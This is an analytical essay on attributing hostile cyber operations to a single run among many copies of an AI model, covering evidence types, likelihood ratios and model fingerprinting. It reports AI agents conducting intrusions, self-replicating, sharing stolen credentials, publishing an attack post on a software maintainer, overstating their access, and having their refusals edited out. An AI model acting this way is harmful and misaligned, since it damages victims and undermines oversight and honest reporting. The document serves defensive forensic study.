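# Attributing hostile operations to one instance among many copies of an AI model

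## What it means to blame one copy of a model

In computer security, attribution means finding out who or what is responsible for an attack on a computer system. Investigators developed its methods for human attackers, who work from particular machines, have particular habits and can go to prison. AI agents now carry out some attacks themselves, and they disrupt much of this work because hundreds or thousands of identical copies of the model behind an agent may be running at the same time. Evidence that identifies the model may therefore fit every copy equally well.

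A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who holds the weights can install them on another machine. Each installation is a copy. Two copies with the same weights respond alike to the same input, apart from random variation. Further training changes the weights and produces a fine-tuned derivative. A model alone only turns input into output. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which it plans a step, takes it, checks the outcome and plans the next. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) defines agentic AI by this combination of model and scaffold. An instance, or run, is one continuous execution of a copy, with its own task, context (the text it is working from) and memory. A single copy can support many runs at once. The operator is the person or organization that runs an agent and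 controls its accounts and machines.

Suppose an intruder gets into a hospital network overnight and locks the patient records, leaving the wards to work on paper for three days. Investigators conclude that the intruder was an AI agent, and that the model behind it runs in several hundred copies in another country. Those copies have no human operator who could be arrested. They pay for their own computing power, and the country's government knows about them and lets them stay. That country is the host state, and the population of agents running there is the tenant. When the hospital's government demands action against the attacker, the host state's government asks which copy it means.

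The tenant is still hypothetical. No known AI agent both pays its own way and operates with a government's knowledge and tolerance. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines the kind of system a tenant would have to be: one that works without real-time human oversight, acquires and spends enough to keep itself running without a fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself between infrastructures, and changes its own behaviour as conditions change. Parts of this exist. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) demonstrated self-replication in controlled tests in May 2026, though a person who launches a self-copying agent poses a different threat from an agent that starts copying itself on its own initiative. A month later, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) still described current agents as incapable of fully autonomous replication with publicly available techniques, but it relied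 on work from 2025, so the May tests are probably the better guide to copying.

AI agents have carried out real attacks, however. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an intrusion campaign by what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work without human guidance. OpenAI has acknowledged that models in its own internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 700 runs in that attack. Unlike the hospital case, both cases had an operator behind the agents.

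### The levels of an answer

An accusation against "the model" can mean several different things. In the hospital case the possible answers would look something like this:

| Level | A possible answer | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights or model family | The attacker ran on this model | Which of several hundred copies, and whether anyone had retrained it |
| Fine-tuned derivative | It ran on a version that someone had retrained for intrusion work | Which installation of that version |
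| Deployment or account | It worked from this server and paid through this account | Which run on the server, and who controls the account |
| Run | This execution, between 21:40 and 04:10, sent the commands | Where the task came from |
| Name | The agent signed its messages "Marlow" | Whether one run or fifty used the name, or an impostor did |

The hospital can observe the hostile actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but it does not hold the evidence for most of these rows. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that such observations do not identify the company that supplied the model, the session or the account behind the agent, because other parties hold those records. If a tenant runs its own copies, there may be no supplier to ask, and the suspect then holds the best records.

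An account is also weak evidence of a separate person behind it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. Csernatoni and Pawlak put the number of human operators behind them at about 17,000, or nearly ninety accounts each on average.

The name is the least reliable level, since it is only text that any other agent can also produce. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant starts a swarm of copies to speed up the internet connection. The swarm consults other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI arrives to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. In the logs, an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the proposed routings. Nobody claims the agent, and its name does not help to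 determine whether it existed only for the length of the intrusion or was a long-running agent in some other company's service.

Identifying one level may reveal little about the next, as a case from February 2026 shows. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an account called crabby-rathbun. The agent behind the account, which went by MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. Willison (2026) identified the scaffold as OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents. Within days the name, the account and the scaffold were public, but the weights and the operator remained unknown.

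In the follow-up post to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh reports that the operator came forward anonymously and explained that they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The name "MJ Rathbun" therefore referred to more than one set of weights. It also referred to more than one run, because the file that defined the agent's character included the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and described the agent's files as its memory. Only a set of text files and some accounts lasted from session to session.

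Even after the operator's confession, nobody could say who had directed the attack. The operator denied having ordered the post or read it before publication, and Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity to check this against. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent had acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator had ordered or approved the post, and 5 percent that a human had written it while posing as an AI. These are one victim's estimates, but Shambaugh explained the reasoning behind them.

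### Why copies make unusual suspects

Unlike a human suspect, a run may be in several places at once and may no longer exist when the police arrive. An operator or another agent can start one in moments and end it when the job is over. In the 2030 story, the small agents that had probed the routers had been gone for months when the FBI arrived. The weights remain after a run ends, and the next run started from them will have the same dispositions but no memory of the crime.

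Duplication is even harder to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. Arbel and colleagues note that whoever copies an agent can copy the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the entire conversation up to that point. Suppose a run plans the hospital intrusion and someone then duplicates it with its whole context. Both resulting runs have a record of the planning, but perhaps only one sends a command. The reverse can also happen when two runs leave their notes in one place and a third picks up both sets and continues the work of each.

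Knowledge that only the culprit would have is one of the better kinds of evidence against a person, but it is weaker evidence against a run. A run may hold the hospital's passwords because it stole them or because it read a file that another run had left. Wijk and colleagues found that the Hugging Face runs traded information this way over a shared message board. Alibis are also weaker, because proof that a copy was busy with harmless work at 2 a.m. clears only one of its runs.

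An instance also has no body that police can arrest. A single conversation with a large model can move between chips in different data centres, even on different continents, so police who seize a server may get only part of the hardware involved. Even if they get a full copy of the weights, identical copies are still running elsewhere.

### The three questions inside "who did it"

Clark and Landau argued that the attribution problem is really several problems. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes between identifying the machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from the home computer of Karen, who lives in Arkansas. George has taken over her computer from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group, whose leader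 recently heard a friend in Russian intelligence complain about the San Francisco facility. Tracing the traffic to Karen's computer would not identify George, and identifying him would still leave open whether to blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Lin regards that choice as a matter of policy and political judgment as much as of fact.

For AI agents, the corresponding questions are what system acted, who ran or directed it, and who should answer for it. Unlike in Lin's case, there need not be a person in George's role. An agent, unlike Karen's computer, chooses many of its own steps, so a complete account of the system that acted may include most of the decisions without identifying any person.

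Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, similarly separate three questions about cyber weapons that states deploy themselves: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. They insist that a finding on one does not entail a finding on another. Their clearest case is NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. A US indictment in 2020 tied it to Russian military intelligence officers, yet the chain of authority behind its spread beyond Ukraine remains undocumented. Attribution is simpler in law when a state uses its own weapon, because the acts of a state organ count as acts of the state whatever carried them out, so it would hardly matter which copy a military cyber command had used. A tenant is not an organ of its host merely because the host tolerates it, so this rule does not apply and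 it matters more which copy acted.

Establishing the facts may not settle who is responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the candidates when an agent does harm: the agent itself, its owner, the developers of the scaffold that gave it unrestricted access, and the provider that trained the model. When agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across all of them. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers a tort case much like Shambaugh's and makes the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs, so identifying the operator is not enough to establish liability.

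*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, outlive their task and keep running without anyone's authorisation. It still attributes their actions to the organisation that first deployed them. On this view, even with a tenant, the hospital would have someone to pursue if it could trace the population back to its origin. But that organisation might be unable to stop any of the runs, and the host state would still need to know which ones to stop.

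### What turns on naming the copy

How precisely we need to identify the copy depends on the decision at hand, as Lin says of attribution in general. The hospital's technicians, for example, can block the attacking addresses tonight without any idea which copy is behind them.

Preventing the next attack takes more than identifying the copy responsible for the last one, and the right response depends on the cause. If one run received a malicious instruction, the host can end that run and block the source of the instruction. If someone retrained a derivative for intrusion work, every copy of the derivative is dangerous, including those that have so far done nothing. If the ordinary weights would have produced the same attack from the same task, correctly identifying the run and ending it achieves little, because several hundred other copies would respond to that task in much the same way.

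The host must also decide whether to go on tolerating the tenant, and that depends heavily on which runs were involved. If one run acted alone, the host has reason to remove that run, but if forty planned together while the rest read their messages and did nothing, it has reason to end the whole arrangement. In an example from Lin's essay, a warship of an invented country, Elbonia, fires on an American vessel, and the Elbonian government insists that the captain went rogue. Elbonia must then show this, for instance by prosecuting the captain or by opening the ship's orders and message traffic to the Americans. A host state that wanted to keep most of its tenant would need something comparable, such as the records of one run and evidence that the others had no part in the attack.

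Punishment, above all, depends on identifying the right instance. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing the wrong AI does nothing to deter the one that acted, and that if several agents share their goals completely, punishing one may not deter the others either. It is also disputed whether deterrence can work on such a population at all. The more immediate problem for the host is that if it cannot tell the runs apart, it can either shut down several hundred copies for what may have been the act of one, or leave them all running, including the attacker.

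## Grouping the traces of an attack when the suspects are copies

The hospital's investigators begin with traces, such as a login at three in the morning or a program that no staff member installed. Security analysts have an established routine for using such traces to identify an attacker, and much of it still works when the attacker is an AI agent. But the routine relies on attackers having different habits, and copies of one model share the same habits.

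### From traces to a named attacker

Analysts first collect indicators, which are traces they can search for elsewhere, such as an internet address, a domain name or the hash of a malicious file. Attackers can change most of these easily. Rani and Shukla (2025) explain in *AURA* that attribution research has therefore moved towards tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), an attacker's habitual ways of working. Attackers keep their habits longer than their addresses, and can keep them even when they change tools.

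The next step is to group the indicators, often with the Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz set out in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (2013). The model breaks an intrusion into events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim, and these four elements are the corners of the diamond. An analyst who knows one corner uses it to look for the others. The program that locked the hospital's records is a capability. If the program reports to an outside address, that address is infrastructure, and other traffic to it may reveal a clinic that lost its files a week earlier. Caltagirone and colleagues call this pivoting. Events against one victim, in order, form a thread. Threads that share enough features form a cluster, which analysts treat as the work of one actor before they know who the actor is.

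Analysts usually give a cluster a number first, and a name only when the evidence merits one. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) reconstructs an attack on a Vietnamese government server and calls the attacker UAT-10147. Microsoft labels groups it is still studying "Storm" plus a number, and reserves names such as Typhoon (China) and Sleet (North Korea) for groups whose origin it has identified. The security company Mandiant tracked the intruders behind the 2020 SolarWinds compromise as UNC2452 until April 2022, when it concluded that they belonged to APT29, a group it links to Russian foreign intelligence.

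Analysts test rival explanations before naming anyone. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described the standard method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts list the hypotheses, then check how well each piece of evidence fits every one. Evidence that fits them all doesn't help analysts choose between them. Heuer's example is a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to help a doctor decide between illnesses. In the hospital case, a run in the tenant may have acted on its own or been given the job by an outsider, someone in a third country may be running the same weights, or a person may have done the work with AI-written tools. A ransom note in the model's usual phrasing fits all four explanations, so it can't distinguish between them.

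The conclusion then carries a confidence level. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), uses three:

- High confidence means that the evidence leaves no reasonable alternative.
- Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing, and that the case for any alternative is only circumstantial.
- Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence favours one answer but that significant information is missing.

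Confidence is different from probability because it describes how good the basis for a judgment is. An analyst could have high confidence that several hundred copies are equally likely to be the culprit. Each claim also needs its own confidence level. The hospital's government might have high confidence about which model was involved, moderate confidence that the attack came from the tenant, and no basis for naming a run.

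Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the classic account of attribution, describes the process as reducing uncertainty on three levels: tactical (how the intrusion worked), operational (what kind of operation it was) and strategic (who was responsible and why). Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree and that its quality depends on skill, time and the political stakes. When the suspects are copies, knowledge can be extremely uneven across these levels, since investigators may reconstruct every command and still be unable to say which run sent them.

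### What AI-run attacks have left behind

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for the group behind the 2025 campaign in which Claude did most of the work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* reports roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies and government agencies. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to common open-source security testing tools. They then split the work into small tasks that each looked like routine work by a company's own engineers, so only the sequence of tasks showed that it was an intrusion. Claude also overstated its results, claiming access it did not have, and people had to check its findings.

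Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* recounts that Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a likely China-linked actor. Anthropic was judging which people were behind the accounts, and it was well placed to do so because a model provider can see how accounts use its models and whether activity that looks separate is connected.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers an operation with even less human involvement. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the evidence came from an exposed staging server where the attackers kept their tools and stolen data. The operation's central tool, a multi-agent system called exploit_agent, compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, identified the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote and ran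 an exploit for it. Google judged that this was the first time attackers had automated the whole process from finding a flaw to exploiting it.

The server held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs through which an intruder controls a web server. Another script removed webshells that rival attackers had planted. Despite this evidence, Google named no group or state. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers based on comments in the code, including a note about where to enter the keys for the AI models. Victim data also showed that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

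Comments are fairly weak evidence of who was involved, because a language model will write them in Russian if asked. The keys are more promising, since each one belongs to an account with a model provider, but exploit_agent also used models running locally, which need no account. It also used several models at once, so a single intrusion could involve copies of different models, and more than one copy may be responsible.

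Google's analysts also observed that agentic attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in traffic and code that make them easier to catch. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) similarly calls ARTEX's traffic "forensically noisy". ARTEX is an open-source scaffold for security testing, first released in July 2026, that attackers have widely adopted. This noise helps defenders notice an attack, but it helps identify the attacker only if it varies from one attacker to another.

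Intrusions that use the ARTEX scaffold with the same model may not come from the same actor. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six actors that have used it, including Onyx Sleet (North Korean), Salt Typhoon (Chinese) and two numbered Storm clusters. The FBI says that models from the DeepSeek Flash family dominate on the attacker-controlled installations that investigators have examined. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet. An analyst who grouped intrusions by scaffold and model would risk merging North Korean and Chinese operations into one cluster.

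The most specific evidence in the ARTEX cases came from the attackers' own machines. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes breaches that seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike identified ARTEX from configuration files and session histories on the operators' infrastructure. *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike also found personal details linked to a possible suspect in AI coding-tool sessions and infrastructure. But CrowdStrike could not confirm the link to the suspect (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026), and it did not name the attacker in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (CrowdStrike, 2026).

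The Diamond Model can accommodate all of these cases if analysts treat the AI model as a capability, like a hacking tool that many groups buy. A tenant is harder to place. Its runs use the AI model's abilities, but they may also choose the target and carry out the attack, so the same weights belong at both the capability and adversary corners.

### Why shared habits cancel out

Suppose the several hundred copies in the hospital case, all with the same weights, were handling a total of 1,200 runs on the night of the attack. Investigators have no reason yet to suspect one run more than another.

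The standard way to weigh a piece of evidence E between two suspects, run A and run B, is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the evidence is if A did it than if B did it:

P(E | A did it) ÷ P(E | B did it)

Multiplying the old odds between A and B by this ratio gives the new odds. Now suppose E is an unusual way of naming files that depends only on the weights. The probability of seeing it is then the same number p whether A or B attacked, so the ratio is p ÷ p = 1 and the odds don't change.

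This result holds however rare the habit is. If only one model in a million names files that way, the file names are excellent evidence for that model, but p still cancels when two of its runs are compared. More evidence of the same kind does not help either, because each piece contributes a ratio of 1 and the product stays at 1.

Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with the same task will differ in detail, and one may give a file a name that no other run would repeat. But before the attack, both runs were equally likely to choose that name, so it identifies a run only if someone has a record of what that run wrote and can match the name to it.

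The cancellation also fails when something other than the weights affects the evidence. Runs can have different instructions, memories, passwords and network connections, and any of these can make a trace more probable for one run than for another.

### What each kind of evidence separates

Copying weakens tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) and tools more than other kinds of evidence. Conscia points out that two unrelated attackers who use the same capable agent against similar networks could leave very similar traces because the agent reached the same conclusions. One attacker could also leave different traces at each victim if the agent adapts to each network. Rani and Shukla's automated attribution system, AURA, compares the evidence with profiles of known attackers and picks the most likely one, so it would probably give every copy of a model the same name. Two fine-tuned derivatives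 are easier to tell apart if retraining changed how they work. The tools used in an attack can distinguish even identical copies when one has access to something the other lacks.

Code style has similar limits. In May, Google (2026) reported an exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. The security company Positive Technologies, summarising that report, mentions redundant comments and data laid out in a way typical of language models' training data. Such features suggest that a model wrote the code and may even help identify which model, but every copy of that model shares them.

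A human attacker's working hours can suggest a time zone. An AI agent does not need to sleep, and the FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, which leaves little time for a daily routine to show. Exact times can still rule out some runs, since a run that started at midnight cannot have sent a command an hour earlier, but this requires trustworthy records of when each run started and stopped.

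An agent's language mostly reflects the people and instructions around it. Cisco Talos, a security research group, assessed with medium confidence that one operator spoke French, because the operator's working notes were in French and the AI's instruction file recorded that its user spoke French through voice input. This is good evidence about the operator. In a tenant with no human operator, language would distinguish between runs only if their instructions or earlier conversations were in different languages.

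Infrastructure can distinguish two copies with identical habits, because they may run on different servers. But two runs on one server may share an address, and a whole tenant may reach the internet through one gateway. Addresses can also change quickly, so investigators need to record the exact time with each one. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a multi-agent attack that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and rotated its internet addresses without an operator's help.

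Model providers often work account by account. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Vehent notes that closing vendor accounts doesn't stop attackers who run open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on their own machines. If a tenant hosts itself, investigators would be left with other kinds of accounts, such as cloud or email accounts.

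Investigators can trace money to whoever pays for the servers or receives the ransom. A payment can help them tell two runs apart if each run has its own wallet, but if the tenant keeps common funds, they can link the payment only to the population as a whole.

The choice of target usually reflects a person's interests, and Conscia expects investigators to rely on it more as agents take over the technical work. When the suspects are copies running in a tenant, the target's value as evidence depends on where the task came from. A task that one run received from outside distinguishes that run from the rest. If the run itself chose to attack a hospital, other runs with the same weights might well have made the same choice.

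Investigators can tell two runs apart by the stolen passwords each holds and what each knows about earlier steps, until the runs share this information, as those in the Hugging Face attack did. Another example is a campaign by VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group, which CrowdStrike first reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes one operator directing agents that shared what they knew while attacking more than 200 organisations in eleven days.

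| Evidence | Separates two copies with the same weights? | Separates two derivatives? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTPs | No, if scaffold and instructions match | Sometimes, if retraining changed their methods |
| Tooling | Only if they have different tools | Sometimes, through different tools or preferences |
| Code style | No, if their instructions match | Sometimes, if retraining changed how they write |
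| Working hours | Only by ruling out runs that were inactive | Only by ruling out runs that were inactive |
| Language | Only if their instructions or memories differ | Sometimes, if retraining or instructions differ |
| Infrastructure | Yes, if they use different servers or addresses | Yes, on the same condition |
| Accounts | Yes, unless they share logins | Yes, on the same condition |
| Money | Yes, if they have separate wallets | Yes, on the same condition |
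| Choice of target | Only if their tasks or memories differ | Sometimes, if retraining changed their aims |
| Credentials and memory | Yes, until they trade them | Yes, until they trade them |

### How much evidence it takes to name a run

Investigators can measure in bits how much information they still need to identify the responsible run. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer that cuts the number of equally likely suspects in half. With 1,200 equally likely runs, the first answer leaves 600, the second leaves 300, and the tenth leaves about one. The number of bits needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of suspects, log2 N, which is about 10.2 for 1,200 runs.

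Picking out one run among 1,200 takes only about 10.2 bits of information, and one good clue can supply a large part of that. Suppose the attacker used a password that only forty of the runs could have read. This narrows the suspects to those forty and provides 4.9 bits. Evidence about the model's habits can't provide the remaining 5.3. Investigators also can't count the same fact twice. If a server has a fixed address, finding the address after finding the server adds no information.

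The figure of 10.2 bits also assumes that every answer is correct. Real evidence usually only makes some suspects more likely than others, so more of it is needed. Suppose a trace is 1,200 times more probable if run A attacked than if any other run did. A started with odds of 1 to 1,199, so the trace raises the probability of its guilt only to about one half. To reach 95 percent, the evidence would have to be about 22,800 times more probable if A attacked, or 14.5 bits.

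Naming a large group of participants is far harder. Suppose 700 of the 1,200 runs took part, about as many as Wijk and colleagues counted in the Hugging Face attack. There are roughly 2 to the power of 1,170 ways to choose 700 runs from 1,200, so identifying the right set takes about 1,170 bits. It takes this many because investigators must decide almost separately for each run whether it took part. Those decisions would take 1,200 bits if they knew nothing about the total, and knowing that exactly 700 took part saves only about 30.

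Investigators need far less information if the runs acted in blocks. If the 1,200 runs were spread evenly over twelve servers, and all the runs on a server either joined the attack or stayed out, investigators would need to identify only which seven of the twelve servers took part. There are 792 possibilities, so this takes 9.6 bits, slightly less than identifying a single run among 1,200. Without such a pattern, the practical way to get enough information is a log that records each run's actions under its own identifier.

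### Clustering by how an agent decides

If procedures no longer distinguish attackers, analysts could look at the decisions behind those procedures. Conscia suggests the term Agentic Operational Patterns for the recurring ways an attack system plans, delegates, adapts and escalates. One agent might give up on a login after three failures while another tries fifty times. An agent might also target the systems that manage user identities before individual computers, or wait for human approval before doing anything disruptive.

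Conscia gives no measurements for the idea, but there is some related evidence. Rani and Shukla's review covers work that arranges attackers' techniques by attack phase and compares the sequences with known profiles, as well as a system by Böge and colleagues that analyses sequences of commands. These methods show that the order of actions can help identify an attacker, but they distinguish established groups, which is easier than distinguishing copies of one model. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, report that AI agents in real campaigns used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Such traces can help investigators recognise an agent's work, but are of little help in identifying which agent did it.

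Traces are hard to group mainly because an agent's decisions have several causes. The francophone operator's instruction file told the AI to launch three to five or more research agents in parallel before writing code for any service, and to try every available method of logging in. A victim might attribute this behavior to the tendencies of a particular model, although it came from the instruction file. The pattern could help investigators link two intrusions by the same operator, but it would mislead them if someone else copied the file or the operator edited it between attacks.

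Scaffolds have a similar effect. Trent reports that VAPOR PANDA's agents switched paths when blocked and avoided computers with endpoint protection, software that watches a machine for signs of intrusion. But the FBI lists searching for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's protection among ARTEX's observed behaviours. The FBI may have drawn that example from the same campaign, or the behaviour may come from the tool itself. Until analysts know which, avoiding protected computers is poor evidence for linking another intrusion to VAPOR PANDA.

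The proposal looks most useful for telling a retrained derivative from the ordinary model. Suppose tests show that ordinary copies retry a failed login more than three times in 30 percent of cases, and that a derivative does so in 60 percent. The hospital's logs contain twenty failed logins, and the attacker retried more than three times in twelve of them. Each of those twelve is twice as probable under the derivative, and each of the other eight is four-sevenths as probable. Multiplying these ratios makes the logs about 47 times as probable if the derivative attacked than if an ordinary copy did. The true figure is probably lower, because one failure probably influences the agent's response to the next.

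From a result like that, the host state could learn that someone had retrained part of its tenant, and which installations to examine first. Investigators would need to test both models with the same scaffold and similar instructions on a network like the hospital's, since a change in any of these could also change the retry rate. The twenty logins would again give a ratio of 1 between two copies of the derivative under the same conditions.

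## What model fingerprinting can and cannot separate

The retry rate in the last example is a crude fingerprint, meaning a measurable feature of a model's outputs or weights that helps to identify the model. Researchers have developed much better ones, and most need no access to the model's internals. The investigator sends chosen prompts, or collects enough ordinary output, and compares how often each kind of response occurs with the frequencies for known models. One reply is weak evidence because a model's wording varies randomly.

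### Two ways to take a fingerprint

Network scanners identify a computer's operating system by sending it unusual packets and recording how it reacts. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) applied the same idea to language models in *LLMmap*. They searched about fifty promising prompts for a small set that worked well together, and chose eight. Some are questions about the model itself, some are harmful requests meant to show how the model words its refusal, and others mix languages. A false answer is as useful as a true one if the model gives it consistently. For example, SOLAR-10.7B's answers falsely named OpenAI as its developer.

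The researchers then trained a small neural network to recognise 42 models from their replies, using 75 configurations of each model with different system prompts (standing instructions) and amounts of randomness. In tests on configurations left out of training, it identified the right model 95.3 percent of the time with eight prompts and about 90 percent with three. A second version can take on new models without retraining, by storing a sample of their replies for comparison. Its accuracy averaged 81 percent on models left out of its training.

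LLMmap picks a name from a list. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, address a narrower question, which is whether two sources of text have the same output distribution at all. The investigator gives both sources the same prompts and collects a sample of completions from each, A and B. The test then computes a distance:

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

S is the average similarity of two completions, one from each sample in the brackets. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). If A and B come from the same distribution, completions resemble each other as much across the samples as within them, so D is close to zero. To measure how large D gets by chance, they drew both samples from the reference model a thousand times.

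"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" describes a statistical test that compares a service's completions with those of a reference model. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, with 25 prompts and an average of ten completions for each, the test detected the typical alteration, such as compressed weights, in 77.4 percent of trials. The paper also reports results for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven did not match the weights that Meta had published, and one differed from them about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, does. Investigators therefore can't assume that two copies under the same name behave alike.

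If the host state let the hospital's investigators query the tenant's copies, they could test each one against the published model. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would flag about twenty of 400 unaltered copies. In their audit, Gao and colleagues lowered the rate to 1 percent, repeated each test on ten samples and flagged a service only if it failed at least half of them.

### Telling a derivative from its base

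A fine-tuned derivative is harder to recognise because it keeps most of its base model's behaviour. LLMmap was least accurate, at about 85 percent, on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mainly because it confused the model with closely related ones such as Smaug, a version fine-tuned by another company. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on the harder task of identifying a derivative's parent among several candidates. LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only 5 of 22 derivatives, and in the top three for 11. Given one true parent and one false one, it would rate the true parent as the closer match about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

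Newer methods are designed for this task. *SetPrint* (2026) compares two sets of replies by how the replies within each set relate to one another and how the two sets correspond. It needs no training, and it scored highest among the training-free methods it was compared with on LeaFBench, a benchmark for tracing models to their source.

Investigators with access to a model's weights, such as a host state that has seized a server, have better options. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes REEF, a method that gives two models the same inputs and compares their internal activations to determine whether one derives from the other. Investigators could also compare cryptographic hashes of the weight files, which would match only if the files were identical. A mismatch would show that the files differ, but not how, and even saving the same weights in another format would cause one.

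Someone tracing a stolen model to its original wants a fingerprint that later changes don't affect, whereas the hospital's investigators want one that reveals those changes. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this conflict in *FLIPS* with "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to disable refusals. LLMmap generally identified these as the originals. FLIPS, their own method, prompts a model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun". The sequences aren't truly random, and each model deviates from randomness in its own way, so tests designed for random number generators can distinguish the models. With 32 sequences, FLIPS correctly identified the abliterated versions about 75 percent of the time.

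The two-sample test can also detect retraining. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, the test detected the change in more than half of trials, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Retraining a copy for intrusion work would therefore probably also change how it continues an encyclopedia article.

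However, a positive result shows only that the outputs differ, which a new system prompt could also cause. Uncatalogued derivatives are also hard to recognise as new. When Richardeau and colleagues left a tenth of their configurations out of the reference set, FLIPS labelled 41 percent of the omitted ones "unknown", and only 23 percent of its "unknown" labels were correct.

### Where more samples stop helping

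All of these methods depend on a difference in behaviour. Two copies, A and B, with the same weights, input and settings have the same output distribution, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1, as it did for runs with shared habits. In the two-sample test, the true distance between A and B is zero, so any difference the test reports is a false alarm. This would happen about 5 percent of the time, however many completions were compared.

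Two copies of the same model can write different texts from the same input if their seeds differ. The seed is the starting value of the random number generator that the software uses to choose each token. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests that compare distributions with checks that rely on a shared seed. An investigator with the weights, the input and the seed could in principle regenerate a run's output and compare it word for word with the text under investigation. This would help to identify the run only if whoever served the model had recorded the seed.

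Some theoretical work reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that even models with different weights can be impossible to tell apart. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, which appeared in *PLOS Complex Systems* in February 2026, use a framework that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study language learning. They treat a model as the set of texts it can produce. An observer sees an endless sequence of these texts, in any order, in which every possible text appears at least once. The models are identifiable if the observer is guaranteed to settle on the right one eventually and never change the answer again. The result depends on how many candidates there are and whether they differ in what they can write or only in how often they write it:

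| Number of candidate models | Deterministic: a text is either possible or impossible | Probabilistic: each text has its own probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite | Not identifiable in general | Not identifiable in general |
| Finite | Identifiable | Not always identifiable |

The infinite deterministic case goes back to Gold. For example, one model might write strings of the letter x of any length, while infinitely many others each stop at some maximum length. If the longest string so far has fifty letters, the source could be the unlimited model or the one that stops at fifty, and a longer string would leave the same ambiguity at the new length. Allowing probabilistic models does not remove this difficulty, because the infinite probabilistic case includes the deterministic one. With a finite list of deterministic models, a finite number of revealing texts is enough to separate them,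 and those texts must eventually appear.

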